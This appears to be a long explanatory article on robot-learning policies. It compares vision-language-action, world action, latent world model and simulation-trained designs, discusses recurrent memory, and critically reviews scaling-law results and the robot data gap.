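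In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from practice instead of demonstrations. In OpenAI's experiment, a simulated hand had to turn a block to a given orientation. The reward at each step was the number of radians by which the block had moved closer to that orientation, plus 5 points for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the block. Training made actions that led to high rewards more likely. About 6,000 processor cores produced two years of simulated experience per hour, and training took about 100 years of that experience, or 50 hours of real time.

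The policy would have needed only three years of practice in a single fixed simulation, but no simulator matches a real hand exactly. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore varied friction, masses, sensor noise and other properties between simulated attempts, a technique called domain randomization. On the real hand, the resulting policy completed a median of 13 rotations in a row before failing, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without randomization.

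### How a network represents an action

Demonstrators often solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose half steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 0, and the robot will hit the obstacle.

RT-2 and OpenVLA avoid this by dividing the range of each number in an action into bins and treating each bin as a token. The network can then assign "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each and output one of them. It generates actions the same way a language model generates text, but this is slow. A chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each would take 350 tokens, generated one after another. FAST, a 2025 method, compresses the chunk into fewer tokens, which made training up to five times faster.

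The other common solution is to start from random noise and turn it into an action in several steps. Diffusion does this by repeatedly removing some of the noise. In flow matching, a closely related method, training mixes a demonstrated action $a$ with noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_\tau=\tau a+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $a-\varepsilon$ from $x_\tau$, τ and the observation. To act, it starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and follows its own predictions to τ = 1. In the example with the obstacle, an ideal network that starts at 0.30 and takes four equal steps goes to 0.23, 0.18, 0.27 and finally 1.00, so it passes on the right. From −0.30, it ends at −1.00 and passes on the left. It never settles on 0 unless it starts there exactly.

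A real policy does this for the whole chunk at once. Diffusion Policy, which popularized the approach in 2023, improved on earlier methods by 46.9% on average. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the default in leading systems. But simple regression can work when demonstrations are consistent. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, outputs a whole chunk at once and is trained to minimize absolute error. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, this and related changes raised the success rate from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the policy produced actions 26 times as fast.

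### The competing designs

| Design | What goes in | What it predicts | Pretrained part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | Images, instruction, joint positions | Next actions | A model of images and text | Brittle when the scene changes |
| World action model | Images, instruction, joint positions | Next actions and future images | A video generator | High compute, weaker language |
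| Latent world model | Images, joint positions, candidate actions | Features of future images | An image and video encoder | Needs a goal image and a search |
| Simulation-trained policy | Joint and object positions, goal | Next actions | Often nothing | Simulators differ from reality |

RT-2 introduced the term **vision-language-action model** in 2023. Google took a model pretrained on images and text from the web and continued training it on a mixture of web data and robot recordings, so that it could apply some of its general knowledge to physical tasks. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024, outperformed a version of RT-2 that had about eight times as many parameters. The start-up Physical Intelligence then built π0, which adds an "action expert", a separate set of parameters that generates actions by flow matching while attending to the rest of the transformer. Its successor, π0.5,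 writes a short subtask in words before choosing actions, and could clean homes not in its training data.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, pairs a language model of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It takes an instruction, images of intermediate goals and a description of how good an episode was. The description lets training include failed attempts without teaching the robot to fail. Physical Intelligence considers this training recipe more important than the architecture. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from October 2025, alternates between written reasoning and actions, and transfers skills among two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid.

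General-purpose models are also entering this field. According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks without further training because OpenAI included first-person human video and data from remotely operated robots in its pretraining.

The main evidence against these models is that small changes can easily make them fail. OpenVLA and π0 both score above 90% on LIBERO, but Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which both dropped to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. π0.5 did somewhat better, scoring 38% on one group of tasks. In another test, a new camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. These models have apparently memorized much of what they do on LIBERO.

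**World action models.** A model pretrained on pictures and captions has learned what a cup is, but its only lessons about how a cup moves come from robot actions. World action models instead start from a network that generates video, and learn to predict

$$p(O_{t+1:t+k},\,A_t \mid o_t,\,\ell_t)$$

where $O$ stands for future images or a compressed form of them. Early versions generated a video of the task and used a second network to work out which actions would produce it. The humanoid maker 1X still derives actions from generated video, and says its model can handle new objects and motions without pretraining on large amounts of robot data.

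Runway, a company known for video generation, released Praxis-1 in September 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* describes a single open-weight model that takes camera images, the robot's state and a task, and outputs actions. Users train it further for each new type of robot. NVIDIA's rival model, Cosmos 3 Policy, predicts actions and future camera views together. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the 4-billion-parameter version runs on a robot's own computer at 15 Hz.

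The larger models are slow. DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, needed a 38-fold speedup to reach about 7 Hz. After each chunk, it replaces its predicted images with real ones so that errors in the video do not accumulate. Its developers reported that, after training on about 500 hours of robot data, it made more than twice the average progress of the best vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar surroundings. That is impressive, but the systems differed in too many ways to show that video prediction caused the improvement.

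**Latent world models.** Predicting every pixel spends effort on details such as the texture of a tablecloth. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, predict a more abstract description of the scene. A frozen encoder turns each image into a set of features, and a transformer of up to 8 billion parameters predicts how an action will change them. The model does not output actions. To act, the robot receives an image of the desired result, with features $z_g$, and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome $\hat z$ is closest to it:

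$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\ \lVert \hat z_{t+H}-z_g\rVert_1$$

The search tries many action sequences, keeps the best, and samples new ones similar to them. The model can therefore attempt a task for which it has no policy, but someone has to supply a picture of the goal. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters also often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

**Policies trained mainly in simulation** are usually much smaller. SONIC, a controller that makes humanoids follow recorded human movement, has at most 42 million parameters. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains hand skills in 16,384 simulated environments at once on a single GPU, and its policy is a plain network with three hidden layers. Such policies suit balance and hand movements, where a simulator can supply unlimited practice, but what they learn does not fully transfer to real robots. OpenAI's robot hand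 achieved a median of 50 rotations in simulation, the maximum the test allowed, but only 13 in reality. With a sphere it achieved only a few, perhaps because the simulation had not varied how objects roll.

Developers can combine the designs. On a humanoid, for example, a vision-language-action model may choose the movement while a controller trained in simulation keeps the robot upright.

### Recurrent networks in robotics

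OpenAI's robot hand used an LSTM, shortly before LSTMs lost their lead in language. Andrychowicz and colleagues chose it because properties such as friction varied between attempts but stayed fixed within each one, so a network with memory could infer them from the first movements. The real hand achieved a median of 13 rotations with the LSTM, compared with 3 and 3.5 for two policies without memory. Each policy had only ten trials, but the difference is large. After five seconds, the LSTM's state was enough to tell whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, which suggests that it had learned to identify properties of its surroundings.

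Memory also helped with imitation learning. In robomimic, a study by Mandlekar and colleagues, both policies below learned from the same demonstrations, but only the recurrent one could use earlier observations. The figures are success rates in simulation.

| Task | Demonstrations and input | No memory | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a rod | One operator, object positions | 78.7% | 84.0% |
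| Put a square nut on a rod | Six operators, object positions | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | One operator, object positions | 17.3% | 71.3% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | One operator, object positions | 29.3% | 19.3% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool | One operator, camera images | 20.0% | 67.3% |

Most of these gains may arise because a person's next movement depends on what they have just done as well as on what they see. The study did not compare recurrence with attention, but *HYDRA* (2023) did, on two tasks, using the same image encoder and type of action for both. The recurrent policy succeeded 84% of the time on the square-nut task and 52% in a simulated kitchen, compared with 78% and 24% for a transformer. But another transformer, which received its input as separate objects, reached 78% in the kitchen, so the form of the input mattered at least as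 much as the architecture.

*A Large Recurrent Action Model* (Schmied, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of modern recurrent models. It compares xLSTM, Mamba and a transformer at sizes from 16 million to 206 million parameters, trained on 894 million steps from 432 simulated robot tasks and video games. The two recurrent designs predicted actions better than the transformer and scored higher on the tasks at every size. At 206 million parameters, xLSTM was best in three of the six groups of tasks and about equal in the others.

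This is good evidence that recurrent models are competitive at small scale, but weaker evidence that they are better, because the transformer followed the old GPT-2 design, Mamba had more parameters than the other models, and some of the researchers had developed xLSTM. The researchers also did not test the models on real robots.

### Delay and memory on a robot

The case for a fixed-size state is stronger for robots than for chatbots. A robot often has to run its model on a small onboard computer, it has to act in real time, and its history grows quickly. Schmied and colleagues note that drones and industrial arms need 100 to 1,000 control steps per second to remain stable. At the higher rate, 15 seconds of movement is 15,000 steps. In their speed tests, the transformer eventually ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU, while the recurrent networks took the same time per step however long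 the history was.

The difference also exists in tiny networks. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) compares a GRU with a 128-byte state to a transformer whose stored history grows from 8.2 kilobytes after 33 steps to 262 kilobytes after 1,024. The GRU takes a constant 0.55 ms per step on one processor core.

Today's large policies mostly avoid the problem of running quickly over a long history. Action chunks and fast controllers mean the network doesn't have to run 1,000 times per second, and most vision-language-action models take only the current observation as input, so they have no growing history to store. Developers also leave out history because a policy trained on it can learn to repeat its previous action. Robot movements are smooth, so repetition usually predicts the next action well, but a robot that relies on it can sometimes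 fail disastrously. When Schmied and colleagues removed past actions from the input, longer histories began to help on tasks where they had previously hurt performance.

But a robot that sees only the present cannot remember which drawer it has already searched. *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, describes a remedy in which a small recurrent module passes its state to the policy as a few extra tokens. *Memory Without Curation* added this kind of memory to π0.5. With a history of 1,451 frames, planning took 127 ms, compared with 91 ms without the memory. The recurrent version was only 11% to 14% faster than full attention over the history, because most of the time goes into processing the current images and text. For large policies, recurrence is therefore useful for long tasks but no longer makes a large difference to speed. The speed gain can be larger for small networks that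 run at every control step.

### Comparisons with the rest of the system held fixed

Published success rates rarely show which design is better. *OpenWAM* (2026) points out that world action models tend to differ in their video model, structure, training signal and method of use all at once. Scores on the LIBERO benchmark are also too close to the maximum to distinguish designs. SimVLA, a deliberately simple model with 0.5 billion parameters and no pretraining on robot data, reaches 98.6%, matching models many times larger.

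Two studies from autumn 2026 isolate some of the design choices. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only what two existing world action models, FastWAM and ImageWAM, learned to predict during training. None of the versions generates images when controlling the robot. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and other conditions.

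| Policy | Training signal | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | Actions only | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| FastWAM | Actions and future video | 97.0% | 55.3% |
| FastWAM | Actions and features of future images | 98.2% | 64.5% |
| ImageWAM | Actions only | 90.2% | 61.4% |
| ImageWAM | Actions and a future image | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| ImageWAM | Actions and features of future images | 96.8% | 80.0% |

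Learning about the future helped, even without generating pictures of it. Predicting features also cut FastWAM's estimated training compute by 73%. The true advantage may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the table reports whichever of several kinds of features did best on these same tests.

Yu and colleagues then applied the method to other pretrained models. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, reached 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus, about the same as the image generator's 80.0%. With 1,506 test tasks, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. People debating vision-language-action versus world action models may therefore be focusing on the wrong difference, although these policies also differed in other ways.

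*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result on familiar tasks. On a simulated humanoid, a policy that only imitated actions beat every version that also learned to predict the future. On LIBERO-Plus, adding video prediction raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. Most of the gain came with new camera angles, where success rose by 13 points. Success did not improve when the robot's starting pose or the layout changed.

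Tang and colleagues also altered the predicted future while the policy was using it. Adding noise to the images hardly affected the robot's success, but swapping their order lowered it by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus. The policies seem to use the predicted video more for the direction of movement than for its details. Tang and colleagues warn that their experiments were moderate in size, and their check on real data measured only how well the models predicted recorded actions, without moving a robot.

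Neither study compares attention with recurrence. A robot policy built on a hybrid language model such as Qwen 3.5 includes recurrent layers, but those layers process the tokens of a single observation. The robot has no memory of earlier observations unless developers also carry the recurrent state from one observation to the next.

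## Measured scaling in robot learning

Finding out which robot-learning model designs gain most from more data and compute takes a series of training runs at different scales, as it did for LSTMs and transformers. A comparison at a single size can't show this. Robotics researchers have published many such series since 2024, but nearly always for one design at a time.

These studies measure two different things. Prediction error is the gap between a network's output and a recording it has not seen, whether the output is a person's next movements or the next camera images. It is cheap to measure and is the closest counterpart to a language model's loss. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. It matters more to users, but measuring it takes a robot and someone to reset the objects after every attempt. Because success cannot exceed 100%, researchers often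 fit a power law to the failure rate instead:

$$F = k\,D^{-a}$$

Here D is the amount of data. With an exponent *a* of 0.3, ten times as much data halves the number of failures.

### Early curves

In 2024 Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots to learn which data helps a policy handle new environments and objects. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most systematic study of the question. Performance rose roughly as a power of the number of different environments and objects in training. Recording more demonstrations in the same setting helped much less. Lin and colleagues then used these curves to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. In one afternoon, four people recorded enough data for about 90% success in eight new environments per task. Robotics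 therefore already has a scaling law that has made data collection more efficient, though for single tasks and not for a general policy.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) pooled results from 327 papers and found power laws for data, model size and compute, with performance improving notably faster with scale than it does on language tasks. This comparison is hard to interpret because the papers used different robots, tasks and tests, and because success on a task can rise quickly while the model's loss falls slowly.

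Pearce and colleagues fitted scaling curves to the losses of networks trained on recordings of human behavior. Zholus and colleagues point out that this work mostly covered games and simulated environments; an appendix includes one robotic world model. The loss followed power laws, but the best way to split compute between model size and data depended on the design. For imitation, the best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.32}$ with one way of feeding images to the network and as $C^{0.66}$ with another. With 1,000 times as much compute, the best model would be 9 times larger in the first case and 95 times larger in the second. For world models, the exponent changed with how strongly the tokenizer compressed the images. A robotics lab therefore cannot adopt the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from language models, or another lab's ratio, without checking it.

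Robot datasets are small enough that networks often train on them several times. *Mind to Hand* (2025) therefore used a version of the scaling law in which each repetition of the data is worth less than the one before, by a fraction $1-e^{-1/R}$. If R were 10, each repetition would be worth about a tenth less than the previous one. The predicted validation losses closely matched the observed ones, which supports using language-model formulas for robot data, but only to predict loss.

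### Xiaomi's hand-held grippers

Recording demonstrations by steering a robot remotely is slow. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) replaces the robot with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so people can record themselves doing a task anywhere. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model trained first on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings, then on about 10,000 hours that came mostly from real robots.

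Xiaomi did not have enough compute to run its scaling tests on the full collection, so it used at most 20,000 hours. It trained the 5-billion-parameter model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data. More data lowered the model's error in predicting actions on held-out recordings. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the error fell and then rose during training, a sign that the model had begun to memorize its training data.

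Each model then received the same training on robot data and attempted four tasks, such as tidying shoes and packing a bag, in homes and with objects it had not seen.

| Hours of gripper recordings | 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on real robots | 26% | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| Failures | 74% | 47% | 31% | 25% |

The paper doesn't fit a curve to these results, but a power law with an exponent of 0.3 matches the last three failure rates almost exactly. Extended to 100,000 hours, it gives about 85% success. Reaching 99% on the same curve would take roughly a billion hours. Three points are a weak basis for a projection, but the calculation shows why developers don't rely on pretraining data alone for reliability.

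Xiaomi also varied the size of the model, training each version on all 20,000 hours of data. The success rate was 61% at 2.6 billion parameters, 75% at 5.1 billion and 79% at 10.5 billion. The first doubling removed about a third of the failures and the second about a sixth. Action error varied less across the three model sizes than across the different amounts of training data, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

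The project web page *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) says the gains "show no signs of saturation". That is fair for the range tested, although the last doubling of data added only six points. Individual results are noisy. In another experiment, Xiaomi fine-tuned the model on four new tasks, with ten test attempts per task. Four times as much data raised average success from 75% to 85%, but success at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60%, a difference of one attempt.

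*HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 4,000 hours of gripper data. Action error on ten tasks absent from pretraining fell as training went on, but the rate varied by kind of task, depending on which movements the pretraining data contained. A single exponent for "robot data" therefore misses a good deal of variation, even within one model. On one insertion task, the pretrained policy did better with 800 demonstrations than a policy without this pretraining did with four times as many.

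### Results from companies that sell the models

The largest runs come from start-ups whose business depends on the result, and outsiders have neither their data nor their training runs.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Generalist compared models of 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters by how well they predicted actions in a task left out of training. The smallest model soon stopped improving, while the larger two kept improving. Generalist calls this a "phase transition" and suggests that the minimum model size is larger for physical skill than for language.

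Three sizes are too few to show a phase transition. The Chinchilla formula also predicts that a small model will level off, because the formula's term for model size stays fixed as data increases. The formula may also explain why Generalist found model size so important and Xiaomi did not. Generalist had more than 13 times as much data as Xiaomi used in its tests, so using a small model would have limited Generalist's results more.

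Generalist also varied the amount of pretraining data and then trained each model further on 16 sets of tasks. It reports that the error on a task follows

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

where D is the number of recorded trajectories. The text gives no values for $D_c$ or $\alpha_D$, so nobody can compare the slope with that of another model. In tests on real robots, where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching, more pretraining gave higher success rates. It did so even when the model received only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks.

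Generalist pretrained GEN-1 (April 2026) on half a million hours of recordings from wearable devices, with no robot data. It then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Success rate | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's advertised averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the averages across these three tasks. The results are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of scale, because between the two models Generalist not only increased data and compute but also improved pretraining, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs on the robot. The jump to 99% could come more from practice on each task than from the larger dataset. The company says that not every task it tried reaches such rates.

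Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that trained continuously for more than eight months because every measure the company tracked kept improving. The company also changed the architecture and algorithms during training, so the improvement is again not due to scale alone.

The cleanest design among the commercial studies is that of Dyna Robotics (2026), which announced a world action model called DYNA-2 in August. It trained on first-person video of people, without any robot data. The company used 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours, each set containing the previous one and drawing on the same sources in the same proportions. It scored every model on the same 100 hours of held-out recordings. According to gmagazine, the squared error followed

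$$\text{error}=0.0691\,D^{-0.018}$$

On this curve, a thousand times as much video lowers the error by only about 12%, and halving the error would take more than $10^{16}$ times as much. But the formula has no term for error that more data can't remove, and some error will always remain because nobody can fully predict a person's next movement from video. Most of the error may be unavoidable, in which case the avoidable part falls much faster than the exponent suggests.

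Success on robots rose much more than the error fell. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some training on robot data, average scores on 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% for the four amounts of video. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then reached 90%. If that task is among the 14 and all count equally, it accounts for more than six of the last eight points. The average may therefore look smooth while individual skills appear suddenly, so it is risky to promise a customer a particular skill based on the curve.

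### A prediction tested on larger models

RoboJEPA, Meta's latent world model, is the clearest case in robotics of fitting a curve to small models and checking it on bigger ones. Zholus and colleagues trained models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets, using up to 9.5 × 10²² operations. They measured how far the predicted image features were from the real ones over nine steps, in scenes not used in training. Meta released the models and code.

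They fitted four kinds of curve to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and tested each on those with 4 and 8 billion. The best was what they call a second-order power law:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

In an ordinary power law the exponent is constant. Here it changes with compute. On recordings from a real robot, the avoidable error falls with an exponent of about 0.22 at 10²⁰ operations and 0.53 at 10²³. The steeper exponent sounds like good news, but it comes with a higher floor. The table shows the error that each fitted curve gives:

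| Operations | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power law (floor 0.182) | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.234 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Second-order power law (floor 0.218) | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.223 | 0.218 |

The curves for the ordinary and second-order laws are almost indistinguishable up to 10²² operations. Beyond that, the ordinary law predicts steady gains and the second-order law predicts almost none. On the two larger models, the second-order law was off by 0.0006 and the ordinary law by 0.0020. Without those models, it would have been easy to pick the wrong curve and overestimate the gains from more compute.

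The floor is not a permanent limit of the design. Zholus and colleagues attribute the near-saturation to their fixed dataset, 6,692 hours of robot activity that they trained on for several passes. The fitted floor also fell when they changed the last phase of training to require predictions ten steps ahead instead of two and to include sharper images. The new method used more compute per step but was more efficient above about 10²¹ operations.

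The world model scaled predictably when built on one version of Meta's image encoder, but not when built on the previous version. A lab that had tried only the older encoder might have concluded that latent world models do not scale.

### Does a lower error mean a better robot?

Scaling laws for prediction error are useful to robot developers only if the error tracks success. In Xiaomi's tests, models with more data or parameters had lower action error and also succeeded more often on average. Similarly, the validation loss of a vision-language-action model trained on more than 20,000 hours of first-person human video correlated strongly with performance on real robots. That loss fell by about the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor.

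RoboJEPA shows that more compute does not always make a robot more successful. In simulation, its success at moving the arm to a target rose predictably with compute. But when the robot had to plan around a kitchen appliance, smaller models often beat larger ones, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. The models had been trained to predict accurately only two steps ahead, while the task needed longer plans. With training on ten-step predictions, success again rose with compute.

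Different abilities also appeared at different budgets:

| Ability in simulation | Training compute at which it appears |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a target | about 10²⁰ operations |
| Moving it while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10²¹ |
| Pushing an object to a target | about 10²² |

The smooth error curve does not reveal these thresholds in advance. Someone who tested pushing only with models trained with fewer than 10²² operations would have seen no success.

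On a real arm, RoboJEPA's success generally rose with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, which succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but in none of the lifting attempts. These results are weak evidence about which design is better, because π0.5 received a written instruction and RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal.

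Lin and colleagues, and later Xu and colleagues, found that policies with lower squared error in their predicted actions do not always succeed more often, so both groups judged their policies by running them. Mandlekar and colleagues had already found the same when choosing among saved versions of one policy.

In another example from Generalist's post, the company pretrained models on eight datasets and compared them on three groups of tasks, which tested dexterity, real-world applications and generalization. One dataset gave the highest prediction error on dexterity and applications, and the second highest on generalization. But the same dataset was the best on applications and generalization when measured by reverse KL divergence, which takes into account the spread of actions a policy might choose. Generalist thinks such models may be a better starting point for reinforcement learning.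 The rankings conflict, so at least one of the measures is a poor guide to what the finished robot will do.

The results suggest that prediction error can be used to forecast how scaling will affect one design with a fixed recipe. It is much less reliable for choosing between recipes or designs, which a company has to do before an expensive run. 1X tries to address this by running candidate policies inside its world model. It reports a high correlation between those runs and results on real robots, but it sells the robots and is judging its own method.

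### What accuracy costs

Most of these studies measure how well a policy handles new places and objects. Factory robots often work with the same parts every day but have very little room for error. Xu and colleagues tested how many demonstrations a robot needs as the required accuracy increases. They trained a standard Diffusion Policy in simulation more than 100 times, on three tasks. In the main task, a robot arm inserts a square peg into a hole with a clearance P between 4 and 10 millimeters.

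At each clearance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended heavily on the clearance. At 10 mm it was 0.72, so ten times as many demonstrations removed about 80% of the failures. At 4 mm it was 0.19, and the same increase removed only 35%. The network and the learning method were the same in both cases, so an exponent measured for this policy applies only to a given task at a given accuracy.

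Xu and colleagues then worked out how many demonstrations N each clearance requires for a fixed success rate, and fitted

$$\log N=\frac{m}{P-c}+n$$

The constant *c* is the tightest clearance that the system can approach. As P gets close to *c*, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster because it is the exponential of that fraction. For 70% success, the fitted values are m = 14.95, n = 7.55 and c = 2.35 mm. (The published numbers agree with one another only if the logarithm has base 2.)

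| Clearance | Demonstrations for 70% success |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 730 |
| 7 mm | 1,700 |
| 6 mm | 3,200 |
| 5 mm | 9,400 |
| 4 mm | 100,000 |
| 3 mm | 1.6 billion |

Going from 10 to 7 mm roughly doubles the data needed, while going from 5 to 4 mm multiplies it by more than ten. At 2.35 mm, no number of demonstrations would be enough.

The limit belongs to the whole system, and Xu and colleagues could move it by changing other parts:

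| System | Limit *c* |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation in the objects and their placement | 1.00 mm |

Surprisingly, the policy learned better from the less reliable of two demonstration programs. The standard program realigned the peg twice at the entrance of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The direct program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. The standard program's demonstrations were apparently harder to learn from because it did different things in situations that looked the same to the cameras. A company with a precision problem may therefore gain more from adding a camera or using cleaner demonstrations than from collecting a hundred times as much data.

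Network size can also affect whether improvement follows a power law. In a task where the robot rolls a ball to a distant target, a small network improved too erratically to fit a power law, while a larger one followed a power law almost perfectly. Pilot runs with too small a network can therefore make a scalable method look as if it doesn't scale.

The exact formula deserves less confidence than the general pattern. The reported datasets contain 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the numbers for the tightest clearances are extrapolations, and Xu and colleagues used them to fit the second curve. A formula with three adjustable constants will also fit five clearances fairly easily. Each point comes from a single training run, and nobody has tested the law on a real robot. Older control methods can reach high precision without demonstrations if engineers can model the parts accurately.

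### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have made the kind of controlled scaling comparison between robot designs that Gundlach and colleagues, and Droppo and Elibol, made between LSTMs and transformers. Such a study would train two designs, say a vision-language-action model and a world action model, on the same data at many sizes, tune each separately and compare the slopes of their scaling curves. Xiaomi, Generalist, Dyna Robotics and Meta each scaled one design on their own data. Their scaling exponents are not comparable because they describe different errors on different recordings.

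Some work comes close. Pearce and colleagues compared two ways of feeding images to an imitation network at many sizes, but they used games rather than robots. Schmied and colleagues compared recurrent networks with a transformer on the same data at several sizes, but only up to 206 million parameters, which is too small to support strong conclusions about policies with billions of parameters. A recent policy built on a pretrained video model learned from a tenth as much robot data as a traditional vision-language-action model. That saving is large, but it could stay constant, grow or shrink with scale.

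The question matters because advocates of world action models make claims that imply different scaling slopes. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language-action models handle new meanings well but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions. If so, adding data or parameters should improve the two designs at different rates on those motions. Their system, DreamZero, outperformed its rivals, but a single comparison doesn't show how quickly each design improves with scale.

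The gap exists partly because comparing designs takes so many trials. Suppose two designs both fail 47% of the time with 2,500 hours of data, and their failure rates fall as power laws with exponents of 0.30 and 0.35. The relative difference between these exponents is about the same as Droppo and Elibol found between LSTMs and transformers. With 20,000 hours, the designs would fail 25.2% and 22.7% of the time. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence takes more than 2,000 attempts per design, for that amount of data alone. Few laboratories can run that many on real robots, but it is feasible in simulation, where Zholus and colleagues ran most of their more than 50,000 test episodes.

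Even that comparison would leave out whether a robot keeps what it learns on the job and needs less help with the next task, which users care about. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing robot scaling laws describe training before deployment, variety in the training data, or extra computation during a single attempt, but not this kind of learning.

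## Where robots differ from text, and the dispute over investing now

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text already existed. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and points out that robotics has no comparable public stock. Someone has to record each hour of robot data. Skeptics doubt that robot learning can repeat the success of language models because of this and several other differences between robots and text. Meanwhile, investors are putting billions of dollars into companies that expect it to.

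### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), by a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported dataset from remotely operated robots held about one year of experience, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

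The estimate of 100,000 years of reading is about right. Someone who read 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time, or some 17 trillion tokens, and the largest models train on tens of trillions.

The waiting time is much less certain, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. The total would reach 100,000 years of experience in about 17 years if it doubled every year, or in five if it grew tenfold every year. Collection has already sped up a lot. According to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, the data supplier Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, which is over 11 years of experience.

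Goldberg's comparison also assumes that an hour of recorded robot experience is worth an hour of reading, and that robots can learn only from such recordings. But policies can also learn from other data. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase of π0.5, a policy that can clean unfamiliar homes, came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes.

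In hours, 100,000 years is about 877 million. The table compares that target with some recent collections.

| Collection | Hours | Years of experience | Growth needed to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-operation dataset in Goldberg's estimate | about 8,800 | 1 | 100,000-fold |
| Xiaomi's hand-held gripper recordings | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800-fold |
| Generalist's recordings from wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750-fold |
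| NVIDIA's first-person recordings | 1 million | 114 | 880-fold |
| Target of the Chinese retailer JD.com for 2028 | 10 million | 1,140 | 88-fold |

Only the first row contains robot movements, and the others are recordings of people. If those recordings are nearly as good as robot data, the gap has shrunk about a hundredfold, but if they are not, it has shrunk far less. NVIDIA's collection pairs video with tracked head and hand movements. O’Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that the company has released a tenth of the collection.

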